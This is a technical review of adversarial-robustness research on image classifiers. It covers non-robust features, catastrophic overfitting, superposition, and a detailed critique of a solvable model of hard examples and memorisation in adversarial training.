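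To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that were provably robust. After training on the random-target images, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, and Goh notes that nonlinear features might reveal more. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which is the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so robust features could account for more than a third of it. When trained on the fixed-target set, the same classifier got 6.81%, which is below chance. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had built that set partly to address this worry. In the example above, every cat in the fixed-target set has the label "dog" and a feature value of 0.9, so a classifier that relied on the robust feature would still mistake cats for dogs. The reply is convincing, so the figure to rely on is the 43.7% accuracy from the fixed-target set.

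In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for such features in a linear classifier that separates frogs from trucks. Goh split the images into their principal components and found none that was both useful and non-robust. The fine-grained components were less robust, but also less useful. But adding many of the non-robust components together gave a useful, non-robust feature, much like the average of weakly predictive coordinates in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

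Goh could also make a useful non-robust feature by blending a useful robust pattern with a useless fragile one, which exposes a weakness in the definition that Ilyas and colleagues had conceded. The fixed-target experiment distinguishes these blends from features that are useful and fragile in themselves. An attack on a blend flips only the useless part, so the useful part still indicates the original class. A network trained on such images would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images.

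Some adversarial examples are bugs that do not exploit any useful feature. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network cannot learn to classify from them.

### Non-robust features in other learning tasks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a harder objection about what "useful" should mean in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argue that a pattern can predict labels without capturing anything important about an image. For example, a meaningless mark planted in training photographs can trigger a chosen label. In their view, a real feature should also help in tasks that use no labels.

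They built robust and non-robust image sets by the activation-matching method and trained networks on each set in four ways: ordinary classification; contrastive learning, which matches different versions of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134, although the non-robust set's ratio for ordinary classification was 0.645.

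The original definition partly answers this, because it requires only that a feature correlate with the label, and Li and colleagues do not dispute that non-robust features do. Faint patterns may also be of little use in tasks that restore images. That can't be the whole explanation, because contrastive learning does not involve restoring images and its ratio on the non-robust CIFAR-10 set was still only 0.433. The result does not invalidate the relabelling experiment, but it makes non-robust features look more like shortcuts for labelled classification than general properties of images.

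Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to test the "robust" set. Standard training on this set gave 18.93% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85% in the original experiment at the same budget. Contrastive learning on a robust set gave only 0.23% robust accuracy against a box attack of 4/255. Robust features in the data are evidently not enough to make a network robust under every training method.

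### An injected feature that breaks fast adversarial training

Researchers can also add a feature of known strength. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, did this to study fast adversarial training, which replaces the many steps of PGD with one large step. Fast adversarial training takes much less compute, but it sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD drops to zero within a few updates while accuracy against the one-step attack rises. This failure is different from robust overfitting, which is a gradual decline.

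Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a coarse light-and-dark pattern v(y) to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class y:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

The patterns change each pixel value by β. A linear classifier can detect them, so a network learns them easily, and the size of β relative to the budget ε determines how well they survive an attack. With budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, fast training was stable on the original images. With the patterns added, it remained stable when β was far below ε, where the network did not use the patterns, and when β was far above ε, where the patterns alone were enough for robust classification. When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero.

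To see which features the networks used, the researchers tested them on images with the right pattern, no pattern or another class's pattern. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, a network with standard training relied only on the patterns. A network trained with PGD combined the patterns with the original image content. A network with fast training did the same until about epoch 8, when training collapsed and the network went back to using only the patterns.

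In the proposed mechanism, that combination requires a more strongly curved function, because the patterns overlap with natural image content and the network has to separate the two robustly. A one-step attack works only if the loss is roughly linear within the perturbation budget. Once the loss curves too much, the attack no longer finds harmful perturbations, so training stops penalising fragile features and the network can fit the data with the easy patterns. After the collapse, curvature was about 100 times as high as under PGD training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues first removed from each image everything that overlapped with the patterns, curvature stayed low and none of the settings they had tried before led to a collapse.

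This is good evidence that a feature near the edge of robustness can cause the failure, but weaker evidence that such features cause it in ordinary data, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues believe. Curvature does rise sharply in the same way when fast training fails on unmodified CIFAR-10. Removing fine detail from the images also raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0% at a budget of 8/255, but at 16/255 robust accuracy stayed at zero.

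### Features shared by several classes

Robust features also differ in how many classes share them. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish cars and trucks from frogs, but not from each other. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured how much networks use such shared features. For each class, they multiplied the network's final-layer activations on attacked test images by the weights for that class, which gives each activation's contribution to the class score. They then compared these contributions between every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities.

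On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the peak of robust accuracy, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Robust accuracy at the same points was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%. Wei and colleagues suggest that a network first learns every feature that lowers the loss, including shared ones, but that once the loss is low, shared features become a hindrance because they also raise the scores of wrong classes. After a catastrophic collapse in fast training, the total was only 2.1.

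Their synthetic model has three classes. Each class has its own feature, with weight w₁, and each pair of classes shares a feature, with weight w₂. A feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes that have it and is zero elsewhere. For an input from class 1, the margin over class 2 comes from class 1's own feature and the feature it shares with class 3, because the feature it shares with class 2 adds equally to both scores. The margin over class 3 comes from class 1's own feature and the feature it shares with class 2. A box attack subtracts 2ε from each contribution, since it can lower a feature of the true class by ε and raise one of the rival class by ε.

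The loss counts only the strongest rival, so what matters is the smaller of the two noisy shared features, whose average is μ − σ/√π. The average worst-case margin is therefore

$$w_1(\mu - 2\varepsilon) + w_2\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} - 2\varepsilon\Big)$$

Training maximises this margin minus a penalty on squared weights, so it sets w₂ to zero once ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2 but keeps w₁ positive until ε reaches μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it drops the shared features at an ε of about 0.36 and the classes' own features only at 0.5. Softer labels, which give the wrong classes a small share of the probability, raise the threshold for dropping the shared features. That fits the finding that networks trained on another network's graded predictions keep their shared features to the end.

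Wei and colleagues also prove that more weight on shared features, up to w₁, helps robust classification, but only against one rival class at a time. At ε = 0.4 in the same example, weighting both kinds of feature equally raises the chance of beating a given rival from about 66% to 71%. But the classifier has to beat both rivals, and the chance of that falls from 66% to 57%. At ε = 0.1, shared features raise overall robust accuracy, but training keeps them in that case. The model explains why training drops shared features better than it explains why dropping them would hurt. In the experiments, the link between losing shared features and falling robust accuracy is a correlation, though it appeared on three datasets, under box and Euclidean attacks, and in both convolutional networks and transformers.

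### Interference between features

A rival account attributes adversarial vulnerability to how a network stores its features. Under superposition, stored features overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others. If fifty features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the target's apparent value by 0.5. This rarely happens with natural inputs because most features are absent from most images. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in small networks, and that vulnerability closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension.

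*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended this toy model. Its network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them, while an attacker can change the input by about 10% of its length. The network represents more features when each feature is rarer. Across 30 levels of rarity, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per unit, apart from a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per unit.

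Nobody can count the features of a real network directly. Gorton and Lewis took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against Euclidean attacks of different sizes, and fitted sparse autoencoders to their activations. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few active units at a time, and its error should be larger when more features overlap. The error was smaller for more robust networks. In the last stage, PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder units as clean images did. But reconstruction error is an indirect measure, and adversarial training may simplify activations in other ways. Some details of the set-up are also unclear, because the paper lists layer widths of up to 2,048, while ResNet-18 has at most 512.

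Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads over a sparse autoencoder's units. In small networks, adversarial training raised this number by up to 100% on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep layers, with larger increases in wider networks. The two papers may be compatible, since ImageNet is a much harder task and Bereska and colleagues expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features on hard tasks. But if a network can become more robust while storing more features, it is hard to see superposition as the main cause of vulnerability to adversarial examples.

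In the most direct test, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. In its synthetic task, the input holds evidence for several classes and the label is the class with the most, so the researchers could check whether an attack had changed the true answer. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD's perturbations closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between features (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97).

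The role of superposition in image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions, overlaps between class directions predicted well how an attack affected other classes (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, one per class, the correlation was only 0.16. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the correlation again without a narrow layer, apparently by making the network use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that superposition is necessary for vulnerability.

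### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts can be combined. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tested this in the network with 20 hidden units by planting 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer for the network to pack in. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack budget, 10% of the average input length, was several times the largest value a weak feature could take.

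The two accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, fragility depends on the data and the attacker's budget. If interference is the cause, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the class. Both accounts can explain the relabelling experiment. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the perturbations contain weak patterns that occur naturally in the target class. Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can recover something that works on clean images.

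Attacks that transfer between networks also have two explanations. Either the networks learned the same non-robust features, or similar data led them to arrange their features in similar ways. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the input forced networks into the same arrangement. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between different designs of classifier but poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even with the same images. This is hard to explain by the data alone. Interference could explain it if each task leads to a different arrangement of features, but Stevinson and colleagues did not compare networks trained on different tasks.

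The loss of standard accuracy provides a clearer test. If adversarial training discards predictive information, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a larger network cannot recover it, but extra width should reduce the loss of accuracy if it comes from storing features with less overlap. However, widening a network changes its capacity as well as its overlaps, so better results from a wider network would not show that interference caused the loss. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it is still unresolved whether reducing overlap in a network of fixed capacity can improve robustness without harming performance.

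## A solvable model with a memorisation feature

Robust and non-robust features do not account for everything that adversarial training fits. Lee and colleagues trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images, then attacked both on those 5,000. The first network labelled up to 100% of them correctly and the second almost none. If the images had robust features, the second network could have learned the same features from the other 45,000 images and got some of the 5,000 right. The first network could not have withstood the attack if the images had only non-robust features. Lee and colleagues conclude that there must be a third kind of feature, which is robust on training images and non-robust on new ones.

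They also explain why an attack makes difficult examples harder still. With the logistic loss, an example at distance D on the correct side of the decision boundary contributes a gradient whose size is proportional to 1/(1 + e^D), if all inputs have about the same length. This factor is 0.27 for a hard example at distance 1 and 0.05 for an easy one at distance 3. An attack that moves both 1 closer to the boundary raises the factors to 0.50 and 0.12, so the gap between them grows from 0.22 to 0.38. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap always grows if the attack is smaller than the average of the two distances.

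Neither argument shows how hard examples affect accuracy on new inputs. To study this, in a paper first published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Lee and colleagues added a memorisation coordinate to the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

### The model and its trained weights

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input has d + 2 coordinates. Their means depend on the type of example:

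| Coordinate | Typical example | Hard example in training | New hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, x₀ | ηy | empty | empty |
| Weak, x₁ to x_d | βηy | βηy | βηy |
| Memorisation, x_{d+1} | empty | ηy | βηy |

Empty coordinates are zero, and all others have Gaussian noise with variance one. The constant β lies between 0 and 1, and the perturbation budget satisfies βη < ε < η, so an attack can reverse a mean of βη but not a mean of η. In training, the memorisation coordinate is therefore as robust for hard examples as x₀ is for typical ones, but on new hard examples it is no better than a weak coordinate.

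The training set has m typical and n hard examples. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, where w is a weight vector of length one and b is a constant bias. As in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, training minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). Lee and colleagues assume that no input is longer than one, so the margin never exceeds one and the hinge loss equals one minus the margin. Training therefore maximises the average margin under attack.

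The mean of each weak coordinate is smaller than the budget, so by the zero-weight rule training discards all d of them. The robust coordinate contributes to the average margin only on typical examples and the memorisation coordinate only on hard ones, which leaves

$$\frac{m}{m+n}\,w_0(\eta-\varepsilon) \;+\; \frac{n}{m+n}\,w_{d+1}(\eta-\varepsilon), \qquad w_0^2+w_{d+1}^2=1$$

This is (η − ε)/(m + n) times the dot product of (w₀, w_{d+1}) with (m, n). A vector of fixed length has the largest dot product with (m, n) when it points the same way, so

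$$w_0=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{d+1}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

As the hard share grows, weight moves from the robust coordinate to the memorisation coordinate. With a hard share of 20%, for example, the robust weight is 0.97 and the memorisation weight is 0.24.

### The effect of more hard examples

Only one coordinate with a nonzero weight is present in any given input, which makes the accuracies easy to calculate. For a typical input, the score in favour of the true label is w₀(y·x₀) + yb. Dividing by w₀ leaves a Gaussian variable with variance one and mean μ, plus yg, where g = b/w₀. The classifier is right with probability Φ(μ + g) for the class y = +1 and Φ(μ − g) for the class y = −1, so with equal classes its accuracy is

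$$A(\mu,g)=\tfrac12\big[\Phi(\mu+g)+\Phi(\mu-g)\big]$$

The same formula covers hard inputs, with g = b/w_{d+1}. The four cases are:

| | μ without attack | μ under attack | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs | η | η − ε | b√(m² + n²)/m |
| New hard inputs | βη | βη − ε | b√(m² + n²)/n |

Suppose b is positive (a negative b gives the same accuracies). The slope of A with respect to g is ½[φ(μ + g) − φ(μ − g)], where φ is the Gaussian bell curve. If μ is positive, μ + g is further from zero than μ − g, so φ(μ + g) is smaller and accuracy falls as g grows, whereas accuracy rises with g if μ is negative. In both cases accuracy approaches 50%, because a large enough bias makes the classifier give every input the same label.

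Adding hard examples raises g for typical inputs. The mean for these inputs is positive with or without an attack, so both standard and robust accuracy fall, which is the first of the paper's two main theorems. For new hard inputs, adding hard examples lowers g. The mean for these inputs is positive without an attack and negative under one, so standard accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls, which is the second theorem. Lee and colleagues conclude that adding hard examples always lowers robust accuracy but can raise or lower overall standard accuracy.

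To find out which way it goes, they compare the slopes of the two standard accuracies with respect to n. The exact slopes contain exponentials, which they simplify by replacing e^z with 1 + z. The slopes become

$$\text{typical: } -\frac{b^2\eta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{n}{m^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{hard: } +\frac{b^2\eta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{\beta m^2}{n^3}$$

If the test set contains typical and hard inputs in the ratio m to n, the overall slope is proportional to −n/m + βm²/n². It is positive or zero when n³ ≤ βm³. With β = 0.25, this condition holds as long as hard inputs make up no more than about 39% of the test set. Lee and colleagues consider the condition normal for real data, where most examples are typical.

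The paper has no numerical example, but its formulas are easy to evaluate. With η = 2, β = 0.25, ε = 1 and b = 0.5, they give:

| Hard share | Typical, standard | Typical, robust | Hard, standard | Hard, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.3% | 81.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 96.3% | 81.1% | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| 50% | 94.9% | 78.6% | 65.2% | 34.8% |

All four columns move in the direction the theorems require, but the changes for typical inputs are tiny, about 0.2 points of robust accuracy for a hard share of 20%. Robust accuracy on hard inputs falls more, but it starts from 50%, which a classifier gets by giving every input the same label.

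### With no bias, the hard share has no effect

The checks from here on are not in the paper. Each starts from the equations of Lee and colleagues and changes an assumption.

Their proof assumes that b is not zero. If b is zero, g is zero for every n, and each accuracy is Φ(μ). In the example, standard and robust accuracy are 97.7% and 84.1% on typical inputs, and 69.1% and 30.9% on new hard inputs. These figures are the same for any share of hard examples above zero and below 100%. Training still moves weight to the memorisation coordinate, but a typical input is zero there. The smaller weight on x₀ shrinks the score without changing its sign, and the label depends only on the sign.

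With b = 0.5, the smaller weight affects accuracy because the bias does not shrink with it. With no hard examples, the classifier under attack is right on 93.3% of typical inputs with y = +1, the class the bias favours, and 69.1% of those with y = −1. At a hard share of 50%, the robust weight is 0.71 and these accuracies are 95.6% and 61.5%, so the overall drop comes entirely from the y = −1 class.

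Nothing in the training problem produces such a bias. Lee and colleagues' formulation includes w but not b. Adding b would not change the simplified loss, since it raises the margin in one class by as much as it lowers the margin in the other. The full hinge loss is the same for b and −b because the two classes are mirror images. This loss is convex, so the midpoint, b = 0, is at least as good as either.

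Related work on Gaussian classes reached similar conclusions. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) derived the most robust classifier for two Gaussian classes under a box attack. Its bias is half the logarithm of the ratio of the class frequencies, which is zero when the classes are equally common. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) found that, for Euclidean attacks, the best ordinary classifier is also the most robust one when the classes are balanced, and the decision boundary has to move only when one class is larger.

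Uneven classes might still be a real reason for a bias. The hard CIFAR-10 images that Lee and colleagues selected are spread very unevenly over the classes, with more birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. A network could fit some of these images by favouring those classes in general, which would reduce its accuracy on other images. The model doesn't include this mechanism, because both of its types of example have balanced classes. Capturing it would require unbalanced classes and a bias trained with the weights.

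The fixed bias also interferes with memorisation. At a hard share of 20%, the classifier in the example correctly labels only 57% of its own hard training examples under attack, whereas real networks fit nearly all of theirs. Setting b to zero raises the figure to 84%, but the theorems have no content in that case.

### Attacks on an empty coordinate

A second, less visible assumption is that the attacker never alters an empty coordinate. When Lee and colleagues write out the average margin under attack, they subtract ε on the memorisation coordinate only for hard examples, and on the robust coordinate only for typical examples. Yet a box attack can change every coordinate, and in Tsipras and colleagues' proof for the original model, the attack reduces the margin by ε|w| on every coordinate of every example. It is hard to defend the assumption by saying that an attacker can weaken a feature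 but cannot create an absent one, because elsewhere in the model an attack can turn a slightly positive value of the same coordinate into a clearly negative one.

Suppose the attacker may alter empty coordinates during training, and write h for the hard share n/(m + n). The memorisation coordinate now adds w(η − ε) to the margin of a hard example and subtracts wε from the margin of a typical one. On average, a positive weight w contributes

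$$w\,\big[h(\eta-\varepsilon)-(1-h)\varepsilon\big] \;=\; w\,(h\eta-\varepsilon)$$

This is the zero-weight rule again. Averaged over the whole training set, the coordinate has a mean of hηy, and training keeps it only if hη exceeds ε. The memorisation weight is therefore zero unless the hard share exceeds ε/η. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove the general version. For a linear loss and any distribution, with a limit on the Euclidean length of w, the best weights are proportional to the average of y·x after every coordinate has moved towards zero by ε, with those smaller than ε set to zero. (Lee and colleagues require a length of exactly one, which makes a difference only if every coordinate lowers the margin.)

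In the example, ε/η is one half. At a hard share of 20%, the classifier puts all its weight on the robust coordinate, and its robust accuracy on typical inputs is 84.1%, the same as with no hard examples. Above 50%, it puts all its weight on the memorisation coordinate. With a stronger signal, the classifier can use both coordinates. For η = 4 and the same budget, memorisation starts at a hard share of 25%, and at 40% the ratio of robust to memorisation weight is 1.4 to 0.6. Robust accuracy on typical inputs is then 99.5%, compared with 99.9% for a classifier that uses x₀ alone.

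Training may of course fail to guard against everything an attacker does later. Suppose the weights are those that Lee and colleagues derive, the bias is zero, and the attacker alters empty coordinates only at test time. On a typical input, the attack lowers the score by εw₀ on the robust coordinate and by εw_{d+1} on the empty one. Dividing by w₀ turns the second amount into εn/m. On a new hard input, where the robust coordinate is the empty one, the extra amount is εm/n. Robust accuracy is therefore

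$$\text{typical: } \Phi\!\Big(\eta-\varepsilon-\varepsilon\frac{n}{m}\Big), \qquad\qquad \text{hard: } \Phi\!\Big(\beta\eta-\varepsilon-\varepsilon\frac{m}{n}\Big)$$

The first expression falls as n grows, this time because of memorisation. Training on hard examples teaches the classifier to respond to a coordinate that is empty in typical inputs, and the attacker can exploit that response. The second expression rises with n, which contradicts the second theorem. With few hard examples, nearly all the weight is on the robust coordinate, which is empty in hard inputs, so the attacker controls the score almost completely. More hard examples reduce that weight and, with it, the attacker's control.

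For the example, robust accuracy under the different assumptions is:

| Assumptions | Typical, 20% hard share | Typical, 50% | Hard, 20% | Hard, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper, b = 0.5 | 81.1% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 34.8% |
| b = 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| b = 0, empty coordinates open to attack at test time | 77.3% | 50.0% | below 0.1% | 6.7% |

The claim that hard examples reduce robust accuracy on typical inputs holds in two of the three rows, and the reduction is large enough to matter in the last row. The claim that they reduce it on hard inputs holds only with the unexplained bias. If 80% of the test set is typical, overall robust accuracy in the last row still falls from 67% with no hard examples to 62% at a hard share of 20% and 41% at 50%. Hard examples can therefore reduce overall robust accuracy in this model, but only when the test attack is of a kind not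 used in training. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same kind of attack in training as in testing.

### Bounded inputs and the full hinge loss

The hinge loss simplifies only if every input has length at most one, but Gaussian inputs can be arbitrarily long. In the example, the robust coordinate alone exceeds one in absolute value for 84% of typical examples.

If there were few weak coordinates, dividing all inputs and the budget by ten would nearly satisfy the bound. With no bias, this would leave every accuracy unchanged, since accuracy would depend only on the ratios between the signal, the noise and the budget. With the bias still at 0.5, however, the score would almost always have the sign of the bias, and standard accuracy on typical inputs would drop from 96.3% to about 50%. Rescaling the inputs to fit the bounded-input assumption therefore requires shrinking the bias as well.

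Alternatively, one can keep the inputs unchanged and minimise the full hinge loss, which is zero for any example with a margin above one. Typical examples that the classifier already fits well then stop influencing the weights, so the hard examples have more influence. With the attack that Lee and colleagues assume, 20% hard examples and no bias, the memorisation weight that minimises this loss is about two-thirds of the robust weight, compared with a quarter under the simplified loss.

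The full hinge loss also weakens the objection about empty coordinates. Consider a classifier that uses only x₀, and give the memorisation coordinate a small positive weight. Each hard example gains η − ε on average per unit of weight, while a typical example loses ε, but only if its margin is below one. With q for the proportion of typical examples in that position, the small weight reduces the loss when

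$$h(\eta-\varepsilon) \;>\; (1-h)\,\varepsilon\,q$$

For η = 2 and ε = 1, q is one half and the threshold hard share is one third rather than one half. For η = 4, q is 2.3% and the threshold falls from 25% to less than 1%. If the robust feature is strong enough to make most typical examples safe, even a few hard examples are worth memorising.

Memorisation becomes worthwhile once a classifier has fitted the typical examples, which is consistent with robust overfitting starting late in training. This is probably the best argument for the model's central idea, although Lee and colleagues do not make it. The simplified loss cannot reproduce this timing, because every example has the same influence on the weights throughout training.

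### The condition for rising standard accuracy

The condition n³ ≤ βm³ depends on a further approximation, which replaces e^z with 1 + z, where z is −(g + μ)²/2 or −(g − μ)²/2. This is accurate only when z is close to zero. For hard inputs, g is roughly bm/n when n is small, so g grows without limit as the hard share approaches zero. The approximation therefore fails for small n unless b is very small too.

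In the example, with a hard share of 10%, the memorisation weight is 0.11 and the bias is 0.5. The bias determines the prediction on nearly every hard input, and standard accuracy on these inputs is 50.0%. Adding a few more hard examples barely changes that accuracy but slightly reduces accuracy on typical inputs. According to the exact slopes, with the test set in the ratio m to n, overall standard accuracy falls as n increases until the hard share reaches about 12%, rises between shares of about 12% and 52%, and then falls again. The condition of Lee and colleagues predicts that accuracy rises for hard shares from zero to 39%, so it is wrong for shares below 12% and between 39% and 52%.

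A tiny bias does not fully repair the condition, because the approximation also treats η as small. If b is so small that g is close to zero for both kinds of input, the exact condition is

$$n^3 \;\le\; \beta\,m^3\,e^{(1-\beta^2)\eta^2/2}$$

The extra factor is 6.5 in the example, which extends the range to a hard share of about 54%. A moderate number of hard examples can still increase standard accuracy, but the changes in accuracy approach zero as b does.

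These slopes are for a fixed test set, where only the training set changes. If the share of hard inputs in the test set grew too, overall standard accuracy in the example would fall from 96.3% to 87.5% when that share reached 20%, simply because hard inputs are harder to classify.

### A shared cue or a memory of single examples

All hard examples in the model share one memorisation coordinate, which has the same sign for examples with the same label. A classifier that learns from one hard example to give this coordinate a positive weight has therefore learned something about all the others, whereas memorising an example usually means learning something specific to that example.

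Lee and colleagues suggest recognising hard examples by Feldman's score, which compares training with and without an example. In their model, leaving one of 10,000 hard examples out of training barely changes the weights, so its score is almost zero if the example itself stays the same. The model produces a larger score by changing the example, whose memorisation coordinate has a mean of ηy if the classifier trained on it and βηy if not. With no bias, average robust accuracy on the example then drops from 84.1% to 30.9% when it is left out. This drop comes from the assumed change in the input, but one would expect it to come from a change in the network, since a photograph has the same pixels whether or not a network trained on it.

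*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, separates the shared cue from the means of memorisation. It studies ordinary training on inputs with three parts, using cows and camels as the example. A core feature, the animal, always indicates the label. A spurious feature, the background, agrees with the label in most training examples but is unrelated to it at test time. The rest is Gaussian noise that differs from example to example.

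With almost no noise, a linear classifier first learns the background, then has to learn the animal to fit the exceptions, and so classifies new inputs correctly. With enough noise coordinates, and a background that is much quicker to learn, it can fit each exception using that example's noise. It then doesn't need to learn the animal to fit the training set, and it labels new inputs by their background. Both classifiers fit the training set perfectly. The linear model in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) similarly has separate noise features for memorising, and the number of these features sets how much it can memorise.

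Giving each hard example its own coordinate would change the result of Lee and colleagues completely. Suppose each of the n hard examples has a private coordinate with mean ηy that is empty in all other examples, and keep the simplified loss and the original attack. Each private coordinate now helps with one training example where the robust coordinate helps with m. The best weights are proportional to 1 and m, and the robust weight is

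$$w_0=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n}}$$

with n under the square root in place of n². For 40,000 typical and 10,000 hard examples, this is 0.999997, compared with 0.97 for a shared coordinate. Even with a bias of 0.5, the hard examples would have no noticeable effect on typical inputs. The large shift of weight in the original model therefore depends on all hard examples pulling on the same coordinate.

There is good evidence that adversarial training can make models rely on a shared cue that later fails. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed linear regression with core features, which determine the output, and spurious features, which are only correlated with it. If attacks are limited in Euclidean length, using the spurious features as well forces the attacker to spread a limited perturbation over more features,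 so adversarial training increases the weight on them. This advantage disappears under a box attack, which can change every coordinate by the maximum amount at once. Adversarial training then turns to spurious features only if they are larger in scale than the core features, because a perturbation of fixed size distorts a large feature less. When the researchers broke the spurious correlation at test time, performance fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones. On five image benchmarks, adversarially trained networks also relied more on backgrounds than networks with standard training did.

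The memorisation coordinate behaves much like a cue that weakens after training. It is large enough to remain useful under attack during training, but too weak afterwards. If it kept its mean of ηy on new hard inputs, the classifier with no bias would label 84.1% of them correctly under attack, and training on hard examples would clearly help. A weakening cue is a plausible model of data that change after training, such as photographs from a new hospital or a new camera. It fits CIFAR-10 less well, because the training and test images come from the same collection, so a cue shared by the hard training images should be just as strong in the hard test images.

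## Other solvable models of hard examples

In some other models, a hard example is an ordinary one that lies close to the decision boundary. In others, every image carries its own random noise, and a network can memorise the image by learning that noise. Neither kind of model needs a cue that weakens after training.

### Distance from the decision boundary

The theorem of Lee and colleagues about loss gradients follows from a short calculation. If the hard example lies at distance D₁ from the boundary and the easy one at a larger distance D₂, the gap between their gradients under an attack of size ε is proportional to

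$$G(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{1+e^{D_1-\varepsilon}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{D_2-\varepsilon}}$$

Both terms rise with ε. Each rises fastest when its example is on the boundary, and the rate falls off equally on either side. The gap therefore widens as long as the attacked hard example is nearer to the boundary than the attacked easy one. This is true until ε reaches the mean of their distances before the attack, which gives the theorem's condition, ε < (D₁ + D₂)/2.

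If the hard and easy examples are at distances of 0.5 and 3 from the boundary, their terms are 0.38 and 0.05 without an attack, a gap of 0.33. An attack of size 1 pushes the hard example across the boundary and raises the terms to 0.62 and 0.12, a gap of 0.50. The gap peaks at 0.55 when ε is 1.75 and then shrinks, but it stays above 0.33 until ε reaches 3.5, the sum of the distances. The theorem is therefore conservative. Its limit matters more for a corollary, which states that the gap keeps growing with ε and is larger when the easy example is further from the boundary.

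It is less clear whether this gives hard examples more influence over training. Multiplying every gradient by the same number only changes the speed of training, so the ratio between two gradients better indicates which example influences the classifier more. In the numerical example, the hard gradient is 8 times the easy one without an attack and only 5.2 times with one. For the logistic loss, this ratio always falls as ε grows, because the easy gradient starts small and grows by a larger factor.

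The theorem also assumes that the classifier gets the hard example right before the attack. If the hard example lies 4 on the wrong side of the decision boundary and the easy one 3 on the correct side, the gap between their gradients starts at 0.93, and an attack of size 1 reduces it to 0.87. The hard example's gradient is already near its maximum, so the attack mainly raises the easy example's gradient. Many images classed as hard by their accumulated errors are still misclassified until late in training.

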